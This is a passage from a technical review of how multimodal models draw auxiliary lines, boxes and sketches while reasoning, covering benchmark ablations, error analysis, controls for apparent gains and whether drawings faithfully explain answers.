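V-Thinker improved most at following drawing instructions but still failed more than two-thirds of them. InternVL3-78B, a much larger model without this training, scored 43.4% on the problems.

The researchers also left out individual stages of training and measured the effect on three general reasoning benchmarks.

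| Version | MathVision | We-Math | VisuLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 61.7% | 26.0% |
| V-Thinker without reinforcement learning | 21.4% | 55.5% | 24.8% |
| V-Thinker without the training on points | 28.3% | 62.6% | 26.1% |
| Full V-Thinker | 29.3% | 62.8% | 26.6% |

Without reinforcement learning, V-Thinker did worse than its base model on all three benchmarks, so a builder who stops after fine-tuning should check whether the model has lost general ability. The recovery after reinforcement learning may owe more to practice on visual reasoning problems than to drawing. About 37,000 of the reinforcement learning problems came from ordinary visual reasoning collections, and the study did not include a model trained on them without drawing.

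### Rewarding a description of the line

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVLMath*, trained a model to describe auxiliary lines in words and keep reasoning without drawing them. They work on solid geometry, where they consider drawing code fragile. A flat picture of a three-dimensional figure can make two lines seem to meet when they don't, and a small error in the coordinates can mislead the model.

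During reinforcement learning, a separate reward model receives the original diagram, the description and a reference diagram with the correct lines. It returns a score, *r*_aux, between 0 and 1 for how well the description matches the reference. The full reward is

*r* = *α r*_aux + (1 − *α*) *r*_ans,

where *r*_ans is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets the balance between them. To train the reward model, Guo and colleagues included deliberately wrong descriptions that left out part of a construction or connected the wrong points. GeoVLMath needs the reference diagrams only during training, and no part of the process needs drawing code.

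The 3,018 problems came from more than 350 sets of high-school exams. Guo and colleagues used 302 of the problems as a benchmark and counted how many a model solved at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.89% |
| GeoVLMath-7B, fine-tuning only | 15.78% |
| GeoVLMath-7B, rewarded only for answers | 22.85% |
| GeoVLMath-7B, full reward | 26.05% |
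| V-Thinker (7B) | 13.91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.21% |
| CodePlot-CoT (32B) | 6.95% |

Rewarding correct answers produced most of GeoVLMath's gain. The reward for describing the right lines added 3.2 points, or about ten problems. V-Thinker and CodePlot-CoT both scored below the models they started from, so training a model to draw can make it worse at problems unlike those in its training data.

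Guo and colleagues conclude that training on auxiliary lines works better than drawing them with code. Their comparison can't establish this, because GeoVLMath had trained on problems from the same exams as the test problems, while V-Thinker and CodePlot-CoT had not. On SolidGeo, an existing benchmark, GeoVLMath still led with 42.34%, but V-Thinker and CodePlot-CoT reached 29.38% and 30.86%, about twice the 14.84% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A fairer test would use the same exam problems to train a model that draws with code.

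### Training with SVG

SVGLM adds SVG shapes to the original image or draws them on a blank canvas. Its 8,000 training examples come from the plane and solid geometry problems in MathCanvas-Instruct, whose solutions include pictures. GPT-5 first selected problems whose solution picture only adds labels or shapes to the original image. Gemini 3 then compared the two pictures and wrote SVG for the additions, using coordinates on a 1,000-by-1,000-unit canvas. The developers rendered the SVG over the original image and had GPT-5 reject inaccurate results. GPT-5 also wrote the reasoning around each drawing.

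People then checked a random sample of unstated size. They rated 79.5% of the drawings as perfect, 10% as slightly out of place, 9.5% as badly out of place and 1% as structurally wrong. A badly placed auxiliary line may miss the point it should pass through, and counting those drawings as faulty raises the error rate from the 1% that the developers emphasise to 10.5%.

The same approach can produce training data for other subjects. In *MentalThink* (2026), Gemini 3 wrote reasoning with SVG for a training set of 50,000 spatial problems.

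The developers trained three models with supervised fine-tuning alone, which took at most about two hours per model on eight H100 graphics processors. V-Thinker's training used 512 of the less powerful H20 processors. For comparison, the developers fine-tuned each SVGLM model on the same number of MathCanvas-Instruct problems with text-only solutions from GPT-5. They tested the models on the 1,244 geometry questions in MathCanvas-Bench that include an image. In questions with several parts, each part counts 30% more than the one before.

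| Model | Untrained | Text-only fine-tuning | SVG drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 14.6% | 13.2% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.5% | 23.0% | 29.8% |

V-Thinker, which draws in Python and also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 20.5%. It had not trained on MathCanvas problems, so this result doesn't show that SVG is the better language.

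The text-only control makes it unlikely that Qwen gained 11.4 points just from practising geometry with GPT-5's solutions. But the two training sets differed in more than the drawings. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for the SVG examples with access to the full solution and the finished picture. For the control, the developers generated solutions and discarded those that failed a check, which may have removed harder problems. They also didn't train a version to describe the auxiliary lines in words, as GeoVLMath does, so some of the gain might come from learning which line to add, whether or not the model draws it.

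Another experiment separated the SVG code from the rendered image.

| Model | No SVG | SVG code only | SVG code and rendered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 10.7% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.2% | 23.8% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |

For Qwen, writing the code added 3.6 points and receiving the image added another 3.0. LLaVA gained almost nothing from the image, and the developers suggest the model has trouble understanding several images at once.

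Qwen's full score here is 26.8%, compared with 30.9% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The developers' written summary reports gains of 8 points over the untrained model and 6.5 over text-only fine-tuning. Those figures match the lower score, so the estimated improvement of 11.4 points may be too high.

The developers also tested how much a correct drawing would help. When they gave the untrained Qwen model the reference picture from the solution and written instructions for drawing it, its score rose to 34.0%. The paper lists the baseline for this test as 18.8%, which can't be an average of the plane geometry score (19.1%) and the solid geometry score (20.5%) because it is lower than both. The main results combine the same two scores into 19.5%, which would make the gain 14.5 points.

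The 34.0% scored with the reference picture may not be the most that drawing can offer, so SVGLM, at 30.9%, may not have achieved most of the possible gain. The model given the picture had not trained on thousands of similar problems, as SVGLM had, and a trained model might do better with the same picture. The model was also given written instructions on which lines mattered, so the picture may not account for its whole score.

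The method also worked on photographs. The developers repeated the training with 30,000 questions about objects, using SVG to draw a box around each object, and tested the models on POPE, a benchmark that checks whether models claim to see objects that aren't in the image. Qwen scored 74.4% before fine-tuning, 81.9% after text-only fine-tuning and 83.8% after fine-tuning with boxes.

It is less clear whether SVG training would help a newer model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.8% on MathCanvas-Bench without this training, almost the same as the older Qwen model trained with SVG. The developers left it out of their main comparison because they suspected it had trained on the test questions. It scored 49.2% on trigonometry, where GPT-4o scored about 20%, and text-only fine-tuning lowered its overall score to 22.8%.

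The drop could also have a simpler cause, since fine-tuning can harm a model whose reasoning is already better than that in its training examples. The two stronger models in the study did best when trained on the SVG examples with the least written reasoning. The developers say long explanations probably conflict with what a capable model already knows.

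## Tracing errors and gains to the code, the picture or the reading

When a drawing system gives a wrong answer, its code may have failed, its picture may have been wrong, or the model may have misread a correct picture. Each fault needs a different repair, so it helps to find out which one is common before changing anything. Right answers need the same scrutiny, because a system that draws differs from one that answers directly in several ways besides the picture.

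### Sorting the failures

A person can sort failures from saved traces by working down these questions and stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Fault if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the answer really wrong? | Scoring |
| Did a picture reach the model? | Code |
| Does the picture fit the question, and can a person easily read the answer from it? | Picture |
| Can the model describe the relevant part of the picture correctly? | Reading |

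If every answer is yes, the model went wrong in its reasoning after it had read the picture.

Scoring rules can also produce errors. Menon and colleagues converted GPT-4o's digit answers to integers and marked an answer wrong if the conversion failed. For words, they required an exact match, ignoring capitalization, so a full sentence that contains the right word can be marked wrong.

A picture may be missing because the code crashed, the model answered without writing any code, or the program that extracts the code missed it. In Visual Sketchpad, the code may also have created an image without calling `display`. Recording the cause is useful because a retry after an error message helps only with crashes.

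Whoever judges the picture should see the question but not the model's answer, which could influence what they see in the picture. In the "q" puzzle, if the code had put the vertical line on the left of the circle, at *x* = −50, the picture would have been a "p". A model that then answered "p" would have read its picture correctly, so the error would be in the drawing. Answering "b" from a correct "q" would be a reading error. GPT-4o's actual figure fits the description but could pass for a 9, which is why the question in the table also covers whether a person can read the picture easily.

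A builder can check the reading by sending the picture back in a new request with a narrow question, such as which label is beside the red dot. If the model names the right label but its original answer was wrong, it probably went wrong after reading the picture. When a run has several rounds, the fault to record is the first one the model did not recover from. In the balloon run, the detector missed both balloons, but GPT-4o searched again and found them, so that miss would not be recorded as the fault.

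A builder looking for faults can start with runs that have many revisions. *ChartSketcher* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a system that draws on charts, found that the model reconsidered its drawings more often, on average, on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. To estimate how common each fault is, though, the builder needs a random sample of failures.

### Misread digits and illegible words

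Menon and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors on handwritten digits made of keyboard characters into three groups. If there was no image, they counted a code error. If there was an image and they thought they could easily get the right answer from it, they counted a perception error. Otherwise, they counted a poor drawing. Most of the errors were in perception. The paper doesn't mention hiding the correct digit from the people who judged the images, and knowing it could make a smudged 7 look easier to read than it was.

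A separate test supports their conclusion. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of handwriting images, so the researchers could also test GPT-4o on the originals. It recognised 80.8% of them, compared with 66.0% when it worked from its own drawings. If both tests used the same 250 digits, GPT-4o made 85 mistakes with its drawings and 48 with the originals, so more than half of the mistakes might have remained even if every drawing had been as good as the original image.

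The other 37 mistakes are only a rough guide to what better drawing could fix. Turning handwriting into characters loses detail that no program can restore. But a drawing with thicker strokes or more contrast can be easier to read than the original, so the 80.8% that Menon and colleagues treat as an upper bound isn't a strict limit.

Their test with ASCII words complicates the distinction between a bad picture and a bad reading. GPT-4o scored only 22.0% on images that copied the text exactly, far below its score with its own drawings. Where a person could easily read the copies, the procedure above would count the failures as reading errors. But a different drawing fixed many of these failures without any change to the model. A builder who finds many misread pictures should therefore try redrawing a few more simply before paying for a model with better vision.

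With photographs, errors can also come from the specialist vision models. Hu and colleagues checked a small sample of GPT-4o's runs on photographs and traced most errors to these models or to simple mistakes in answering questions about an image, and few to poor planning. If a detector misses an object, the picture is wrong even when the language model's code is correct, so it helps to record specialist errors separately from drawing errors.

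Singhi and colleagues did a similar check on REIMAGIN, which gets most of its pictures from an image generator. They examined 120 generated images from all six of their tasks and judged that 75% correctly showed what the model had requested. The final answer was right in 87% of the cases with a correct image and 43% of the others. Assuming one answer per image, that is roughly 78 of 90 cases and 13 of 30.

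| Generated image | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 13 | 17 |

About 17 of the 29 wrong answers followed an incorrect image, so bad images seem to have been a bigger problem here than in the digit test. This is plausible because image generators are less exact than code, but the tasks are also very different.

Correcting every image would not necessarily raise accuracy from 43% to 87% in those cases. A cluttered scene can be hard both to redraw and to reason about, so some of the wrong answers might have been wrong even with a correct image. The model also gave 13 right answers after incorrect images. It may have guessed, or used the original photograph and ignored the generated one. An error analysis that covers only failures will miss such cases, so it should also include a sample of successes.

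### Swapping the reader or the drawing

A more direct way to separate drawing from reading is to change one and keep the other fixed. One such test replaces the model's drawing with an oracle drawing, which comes from a stronger model or a reference solution. SVGLM used pictures from published solutions in this way to estimate how much a better picture would help.

Hu and colleagues gave the last picture GPT-4o drew for each problem to two weaker open models, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The table includes GPT-4o's scores with drawing for comparison.

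| Task | LLaVA 13B | LLaVA 13B with GPT-4o's picture | LLaVA 34B | LLaVA 34B with GPT-4o's picture | GPT-4o with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 11.1% | 22.2% | 26.1% | 28.3% | 66.7% |
| Maximum flow | 7.8% | 10.2% | 0.8% | 14.1% | 66.3% |
| Convexity | 50.4% | 50.0% | 81.6% | 87.1% | 94.9% |
| Chess winner | 5.8% | 36.7% | 49.0% | 49.4% | 64.6% |

The gains are uneven, although Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The 13B model scored about 50% on convexity, the same as guessing, with or without the picture. Its chess score rose by 30.9 points, the largest gain in the table. Random guessing among a White win, a Black win and a draw would average 33.3%, so the model went from far below guessing to slightly above it. It may have given more usable answers once it had a board to look at. The 34B model's geometry gain fits a change from 12 to 13 correct answers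 out of 46.

The 34B model benefited on both convexity and maximum flow. On convexity, it came within 8 points of GPT-4o, so a plot of a curve was useful to a weaker model too. On maximum flow, it was 52 points behind, which may be because it couldn't work out the flow from the picture. GPT-4o may also have had information that the 34B model lacked, such as a number printed by the code.

REIMAGIN allows the opposite test, which changes the drawings but keeps the same reader. Singhi and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reader and replaced Nano Banana Pro with two open image generators. The hidden-object score is again an error, so lower is better.

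| Source of the pictures | Path tracing | Collision | Two views | Hidden objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures or tools | 71.5 | 60.3 | 52.0 | 8.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 89.0 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 7.1 |
| FLUX.2 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen image editor | 76.0 | 68.0 | 54.5 | 6.8 |

The Qwen editor scored 13 points below Nano Banana Pro on path tracing. The same model read both sets of pictures, so the gap most likely comes from picture quality. All three generators did about equally well on hidden objects, so a better generator would probably not help much there. A builder can test code-drawn scratchpads the same way by having two models write the drawing code and one model read all the pictures.

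### Controls for a higher score

Suppose a drawing system scores 10 points higher than direct answering. At least five things may have changed between the two, and each needs its own control.

| Difference | Control |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Add the same advice and worked examples to direct answering |
| Computing budget | Spend the same number of tokens on several direct answers and take the most common one |
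| Code execution | Run the code and return its printed output, but no picture |
| Specialist vision models | Return their findings as text, or score the specialists alone |
| Picture | Keep everything else and replace the picture with a blank or an unmarked image |

The prompt can matter a great deal even when the tools stay the same. On path tracing, access to Nano Banana Pro raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 17.5 points when the prompt included handwritten advice on what to draw, but by only 1.3 points without it. When Singhi and colleagues disabled the image generator, they found that it mattered too, so it makes little sense to credit fixed shares of the gain to the prompt and the generator. The same problem is likely with other controls, whose separate effects often don't add up to the total gain.

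#### Computing budget

In Singhi and colleagues' cost measurements, Visual Sketchpad used enough tokens per question to pay for about nine direct answers. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and there are only two possible answers, a majority of *n* votes is right with probability

∑ₖ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *n* is odd, *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes out of *n*. With *p* = 0.6, nine votes raise accuracy from 60% to about 73%. That is as large as many of the gains from drawing, and it requires no picture.

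Real gains are usually smaller because a model's answers to the same question are not independent. If it misreads a diagram, most of its nine answers may contain the same mistake, and voting can't remove it. Finding the real gain requires running the vote on the actual task.

On questions about two views of a room, REIMAGIN generated ten candidate pictures at each request, and a model chose the best. To compensate for these extra attempts, Singhi and colleagues gave direct answering and Visual Sketchpad each a majority vote over 20 answers. REIMAGIN still scored highest with all three models, though with Gemini 3.1 Pro it led Visual Sketchpad by only 2 points.

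REIMAGIN depended on having several pictures to choose from. With only one, it scored 51.0% with Gemini and 42.0% with Qwen-3.5-27B, both slightly below direct answering with 20 votes. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the pictures for every model. Unlike Gemini's result, Qwen's score of 54.3% with ten pictures therefore included help from a stronger model, which Qwen didn't have when answering directly with 20 votes.

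Singhi and colleagues gave direct answering no extra votes on their other five tasks. REIMAGIN used only one candidate picture per request there, but both tool-based systems still used far more tokens than direct answering. The extra computation could account for some of the smaller gains, such as GPT-5's 4.8 points on depth questions with Visual Sketchpad.

#### Code and specialist models

Code can help without producing a useful picture. It can do arithmetic, and writing it forces the model to turn a vague description into coordinates. In the experiments described earlier, models that wrote drawing code but never received the pictures kept most of the gain on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about half of its gain with SVG, which does no arithmetic.

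Visual Sketchpad's detector is easy to test without pictures. If the code prints the box coordinates and doesn't call `display`, the model receives the positions without the overlay. Equal accuracy in both conditions would mean that the detector's information was useful but drawing it was unnecessary. Lower accuracy without the overlay would suggest that the model reads boxes on a photograph more reliably than lists of numbers. This control won't work for every specialist vision model, since a segmentation mask's shape is too complicated to describe in a short list.

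#### Withholding the picture

ChartSketcher is one of the clearest tests of the picture's own effect. The model writes simple commands that draw points, lines, circles and arrows on a chart, and receives the marked chart before it continues. In one example, the chart labels only 2014 and 2016, and the model has to find a value for 2015. It can mark the position between the two years and follow a line up to the right curve.

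Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-72B first on about 300,000 synthetic examples, then with reinforcement learning. For the control, they let the trained model write its drawing commands but returned an empty string in place of each picture.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-72B | ChartSketcher | ChartSketcher without returned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, questions written by people | 82.5% | 85.2% | 81.5% |
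| ChartQA, machine-generated questions | 88.6% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| EvoChart-QA | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |
| ChartBench | 54.8% | 68.3% | 56.1% |
| PlotQA | 73.8% | 76.7% | 72.2% |
| VisualCoT (general images) | 72.1% | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Without the pictures, ChartSketcher lost 12.2 of the 13.6 points it had gained on ChartBench, but only 1.6 of the 4.1 it had gained on the machine-generated ChartQA questions. Huang and colleagues explain that these ChartQA questions mostly require looking up a value, while harder charts need several steps of visual reasoning. This is consistent with ChartBench being one of the two benchmarks on which the model used the most steps.

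However, the control probably overstates the value of the pictures. On PlotQA and the ChartQA questions written by people, ChartSketcher without pictures did worse than the model before any of this training. A model trained to receive a marked chart after every drawing may do worse when the reply is empty. Returning the original chart without marks would be less disruptive, because the model would still receive an image. Training a second model that never receives the pictures, as Chen and colleagues did for competition mathematics, is a stronger control but takes more compute.

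Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on the same data without the sketching method. They present this version's scores, 75.1% on the ChartQA questions written by people and 47.4% on ChartBench, as evidence that sketching works. But this version also lacked the step-by-step reasoning and the reinforcement learning, and it scored more than 7 points below the original base model on both tests. A drawing system can therefore beat it even if the drawings don't help.

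All these tests measure average accuracy. They can't establish whether a particular answer depended on its picture, which requires experiments on single runs.

#### Comparing answers question by question

Averages also hide how many answers changed. Suppose that on 250 questions, returning the picture corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 right ones. The net gain is 12 questions, or 4.8 percentage points. If *b* is the number corrected, *c* the number spoiled and *N* the total, the standard error of the gain is approximately

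√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*,

or about 2.1 points here. The gain is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than 4.8 points.

The eight spoiled answers are worth reading because they may share a feature, such as the Bubble lettering in the ASCII tests. Models also often change a few answers between runs, so running direct answering twice with no other changes shows how many of the 28 differences would be expected anyway.

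### Did anyone need to look at the graph?

On Visual Sketchpad's graph problems, GPT-4 Turbo made its largest gain on maximum flow, but the code could have supplied the answers without the model reading any drawing. Separating these effects requires a control in which the model can run code but sees no drawing.

Hu and colleagues offer the model the NetworkX library for drawing graphs, and their printed prompts for the three graph tasks don't forbid using it to calculate the answer. The library's documentation page *Drawing* describes graph analysis as its main purpose and drawing as a basic extra. Another page, *Dinitz’s Algorithm and Applications*, explains a method for solving maximum flow problems.

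For the three-node example in the prompt, a model could write this program.

```python
M = np.array([[0, 1, 4], [0, 0, 6], [0, 0, 0]])
G = nx.from_numpy_array(M, create_using=nx.DiGraph)
nx.draw(G, with_labels=True)
print(nx.maximum_flow_value(G, 0, 2, capacity='weight'))
```

The third line draws the graph and the fourth prints the answer, 5. Visual Sketchpad returns printed text along with pictures, so the model would receive both. The drawing labels the nodes but not the edge capacities, so nobody could work out the maximum flow from it. Yet the trace would contain drawing code, a picture and a correct answer, so a count of runs with drawings would include it. Connectivity and isomorphism are just as easy to calculate, with `nx.has_path` and `nx.is_isomorphic`.

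The paper doesn't report how often the models calculated the answer, but GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 96.8% to 97.6% on all three tasks are about what we'd expect if it usually did. The LLaVA test suggests the same, since GPT-4o's maximum-flow pictures helped LLaVA much less than they seemed to help GPT-4o. Neither result is conclusive, and LLaVA may have benefited less because it was a much weaker model.

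Both models scored less than 65% on identifying the winner in chess, even though the Python library that drew the boards can also check for checkmate. They would probably have done much better if they had regularly used that function, so a model may not use a function that gives the answer even when its drawing library includes one.

Anyone with the saved traces can first search the code for functions that solve the problem and check what the program printed. Running the same questions under four conditions would then separate the effect of the picture from that of the calculation.

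| Returned to the model | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Picture and printed text | The full system |
| Printed text only | Calculation and other text output |
| Picture only | What the model gets from the drawing |
| Neither | The effect of writing the code |

If returning only the printed text gives nearly the full score, and returning only the picture does no better than returning neither, the calculation produced the gain. The picture-only condition can mislead, because the code could calculate the answer and write "Maximum flow = 5" in the picture's title. The picture would then seem to help when it had only delivered text.

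Even without NetworkX, a model could write its own maximum-flow algorithm in Python. A safer test would replace the Python session with a single function that takes the matrix and draws the nodes, edges and capacities in a fixed style. The model could then choose whether to draw, but it could not run a calculation or add text to the picture.

These restrictions are useful for testing whether drawing helps. Someone who only needs correct maximum flows is better off letting the code calculate them, as Lee and colleagues did when their tutor scored 100%. The user can still see the picture, but the model may not need it.

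## What a person can learn from the drawings

A drawing can help the user as well as the model. Someone who asks how many mugs are on a shelf can compare the model's numbered boxes with the mugs more easily than they can check a paragraph of reasoning. It is harder to tell from the boxes how the model reached its answer.

### The case for drawings as explanations

Hu and colleagues write that Visual Sketchpad makes models more interpretable because it shows their reasoning in sketches as well as in language. In the balloon run, for example, a reader could see immediately that the detector had missed both balloons.

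*Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* makes a similar case for SVG, because a person can check each drawn step and correct a line that is wrong. The coordinates also allow checks that are too fine for the eye. In the earlier SVG triangle, a line from A to (540, 400) misses a right angle with BC by about 3 degrees, which few people would notice. But BC runs (−600, −600) and the line runs (440, −400), so their dot product is

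(−600 × 440) + (−600 × −400) = −24,000.

For perpendicular lines it would be zero.

A reader can also rerun the code to confirm that it produces the picture in the trace, but this doesn't show what the model did with the picture.

Collins and colleagues built SketchVLM because they found long text answers hard for users to verify. When a user asks how to check a car's oil, for example, SketchVLM marks the relevant parts on the user's photograph. The marks are in a separate SVG layer, which leaves the photograph intact. By contrast, when the image generator Nano Banana Pro drew the path of a falling ball, it often removed ledges from the picture, which changed the problem.

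### Four questions about a drawing

These arguments concern several different things that a reader may want to know.

| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| What did the model draw? | Look at the picture and read or rerun the code |
| Is the drawing correct? | Compare it with the question and any original image |
| Does it agree with the stated answer? | Work out an answer from the drawing alone and compare the two |
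| Did it produce the answer? | Change or remove the drawing and see whether the answer changes |

A careful reader can answer the first three from the question and the trace, but it takes an experiment to tell whether the drawing caused the model's answer.

A drawing can be wrong and still agree with the answer, or be correct and contradict it. Similarly, *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a study of how well models' reasoning matches the images they receive, notes that a model can reach a right answer through inaccurate steps or a wrong answer through accurate ones.

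The word "faithful" adds to the confusion. *Journey Before Destination* uses it for reasoning that matches the image, while Collins and colleagues use it for drawings that match the model's stated answer. Elsewhere in this subject, "faithful" means that the drawing produced the answer, but neither of these uses requires that.

### Do people draw the same lines?

Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's plans with human judgement. On the geometry problems, people drew the same auxiliary line as GPT-4o 80% of the time. For photographs, two people reviewed GPT-4o's full plans for 70 problems, 10 from each of the seven tasks, and rated 92.8% of them valid, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

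The geometry comparison used the whole test set. The accuracy scores suggest that this was 24 or 48 problems, so 80% would be about 19 or 38. Hu and colleagues don't say how many people drew lines. This is still the more demanding comparison, because approving a sensible plan is easier than independently choosing the same line.

Both results suggest that GPT-4o usually chose something reasonable to draw, but they don't show that it needed the drawing. Drawing raised its geometry score by only about 4 points, so most of the problems it solved with a line could probably be solved without one.

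### What SketchVLM measured

SketchVLM prompts the model to write all the strokes before its final answer, each as a list of points. A program converts the points into lines or smooth curves. In one example, the model traces a falling ball in five strokes and answers that it will land in container 3.

In SketchVLM's main results, the model wrote all the strokes and the answer in a single reply, so it never received the rendered image. The results therefore test the drawings as explanations for people, not as images for the model to re-read. The model wrote the strokes before the answer, so they could still affect it as text.

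#### Accuracy

The abstract reports an accuracy gain of "up to" 28.5 percentage points, which is the difference between SketchVLM's average over four tasks (84.4%) and the average for three other drawing systems (55.9%). Two of those systems, ViLaSR and ThinkMorph, were built from much smaller models than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the gap is weak evidence of the value of drawing. A better comparison is between SketchVLM and the same models answering directly.

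| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with SketchVLM | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with SketchVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ball, hand-made pictures (VPCT) | 89.3% | 96.0% | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Falling ball, simulated pictures | 83.8% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Checking a path through a maze | 99.3% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Counting objects | 93.0% | 94.5% | 72.0% | 75.4% |

On average, Gemini gained 0.7 points and GPT-5 gained 3.2. Some of GPT-5's gain may come from the coordinate grid that SketchVLM adds to its images. With the grid but no drawing, GPT-5 scored 67.0% on VPCT and 98.0% on mazes, higher than its maze score with drawing.

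The results for open models were also mixed. On counting, SketchVLM raised Kimi K3's score from 86.2% to 93.7% but lowered Qwen3.5-397B's from 74.3% to 58.2%. A builder who adds drawings for the user's benefit should therefore check that they don't make the answers worse.

#### Agreement and quality

To measure agreement, Collins and colleagues gave the drawings, without the text answers, to another model, Gemini 3 Flash. It inferred an answer from each drawing, and the researchers counted how often that answer matched the original model's. They did this for both falling-ball tasks and the mazes.

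The judge also rated the drawings from 1 to 5 for plausibility and clarity. Under the rubric for falling balls, for instance, a path lost points if it went through a wall or moved upward for no reason. Three people used the same scale to rate a sample of 50 drawings per task from each system.

| System | Agreement with answer | Quality, rated by the judge | Quality, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
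| SketchVLM with GPT-5 | 95.5% | 2.26 | 3.70 |
| SketchVLM with Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 3.70 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 71.6% | 2.60 | 3.08 |
| ThinkMorph | 46.8% | 1.63 | 1.24 |
| ViLaSR | 28.6% | 1.81 | 1.74 |

The human graders agreed closely with one another (weighted kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with the model judge (0.51). The judge sometimes failed to notice when a path went through a wall. It also ranked GPT-5's drawings below Nano Banana Pro's, while people ranked them above. These disagreements are a reason to have people grade a sample whenever a model grades drawings.

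A drawing can match the model's answer when both are wrong. On VPCT, GPT-5's drawings matched its answers 99% of the time, but only 70% of its answers were right, so nearly all of its wrong answers must have come with a drawing that showed the same wrong container. A user who checked only whether the drawing supported the answer would have accepted almost all of these wrong answers.

Checking the drawing against the picture is more useful. Collins and colleagues inspected 100 VPCT responses from each model. They found errors in 44% of GPT-5's drawings, mostly paths that crossed walls or changed direction in midair, and in 9% of Gemini's. Only about 30% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, so at least about 14 of its 100 responses must have had a faulty drawing but a correct answer. An error in a drawing is a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

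The researchers also examined 101 maze questions on which the judge's inferred answer differed from the model's. The published percentages imply that 43 of these came from GPT-5, and that the drawing directly contradicted the answer in 22 of them. Another 15 were the judge's mistakes, so true agreement was somewhat higher than measured. Contradictions are useful because they reveal a problem even to a user who doesn't know the right answer.

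### A plausible plan can be a poor guide

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation.

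By this standard, Hu and colleagues' study measured plausibility. The raters could judge whether a plan made sense but had no access to the computation that produced the answer. The same is true of the people who rated SketchVLM's drawings.

Training can also lead models to produce human-like plans whether or not they follow them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that models' explanations are plausible by default because training on human text rewards human-like answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's plans resemble human ones because it has seen similar reasoning in its training data. A model trained on many geometry solutions may draw a parallel line because such solutions usually contain one, even if it then calculates the angle from the diagram's code.

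Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify, and the same caution applies to drawing code. A person can follow every command that produced a picture without learning whether the picture affected the answer. For example, Wang, Peng and colleagues (*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, 2026) found that in systems that crop and enlarge images, the returned images often had no causal effect on the answer.

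Testing whether drawings help users catch mistakes wouldn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show why by imagining a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Tidy drawings could help users in the same way if a model drew more neatly on questions that were easy for it.

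Collins and colleagues conclude that users can "reliably" check a model's reasoning from the drawings, but they only had raters grade the drawings. They didn't test whether people caught more wrong answers with drawings than without. That test would be worth running, because many users mainly want to know whether to trust an answer. The researchers also warn that users may trust incorrect sketches too much, and advise careful checking in medical, legal and other high-stakes uses.

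Plausibility may still be weak evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared GPT-4o's ratings of text explanations with a measure of whether the explanations reflected the causes of the models' answers. The two were positively correlated, but the researchers urge caution because their sample was small. It is unclear whether the same holds for drawings.

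### What the boxes show in a wrong count

Suppose a photograph shows eight mugs on a shelf, one of them half hidden behind a jug. A model draws seven numbered boxes, one around each fully visible mug, and answers "seven".

The user can quickly see that the drawing agrees with the answer and that the mistake is the half-hidden mug, which has no box. Without the boxes, the user would have to count the mugs themselves and still wouldn't know which one the model had left out.

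The boxes don't explain why the model skipped that mug. There are several possible reasons, and each suggests a different repair.

| Possible reason | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| The model didn't detect the mug | Give it a closer view or a separate detector |
| It mistook the mug for part of the jug | Give it a closer view of the two objects |
| It decided that half-hidden mugs don't count | State in the question that they do |
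| It settled on seven first and drew boxes to match | Ask for the boxes first, then request a count in a new step |

All of these would produce the same seven boxes. Even if the boxes come before the number in the reply, the model may have chosen "seven" before it drew the first box, because models such as GPT-5 can reason before they write a visible reply.

A more detailed trace can narrow the possibilities. If a specialist vision model placed the boxes and its printed output lists only seven boxes, that model caused the omission in the drawing. But the vision-language model might have counted the mugs in the original photograph and made the same mistake independently. The user could ask the vision-language model why it left out the mug, but its reply would be another plausible explanation that needs checking.

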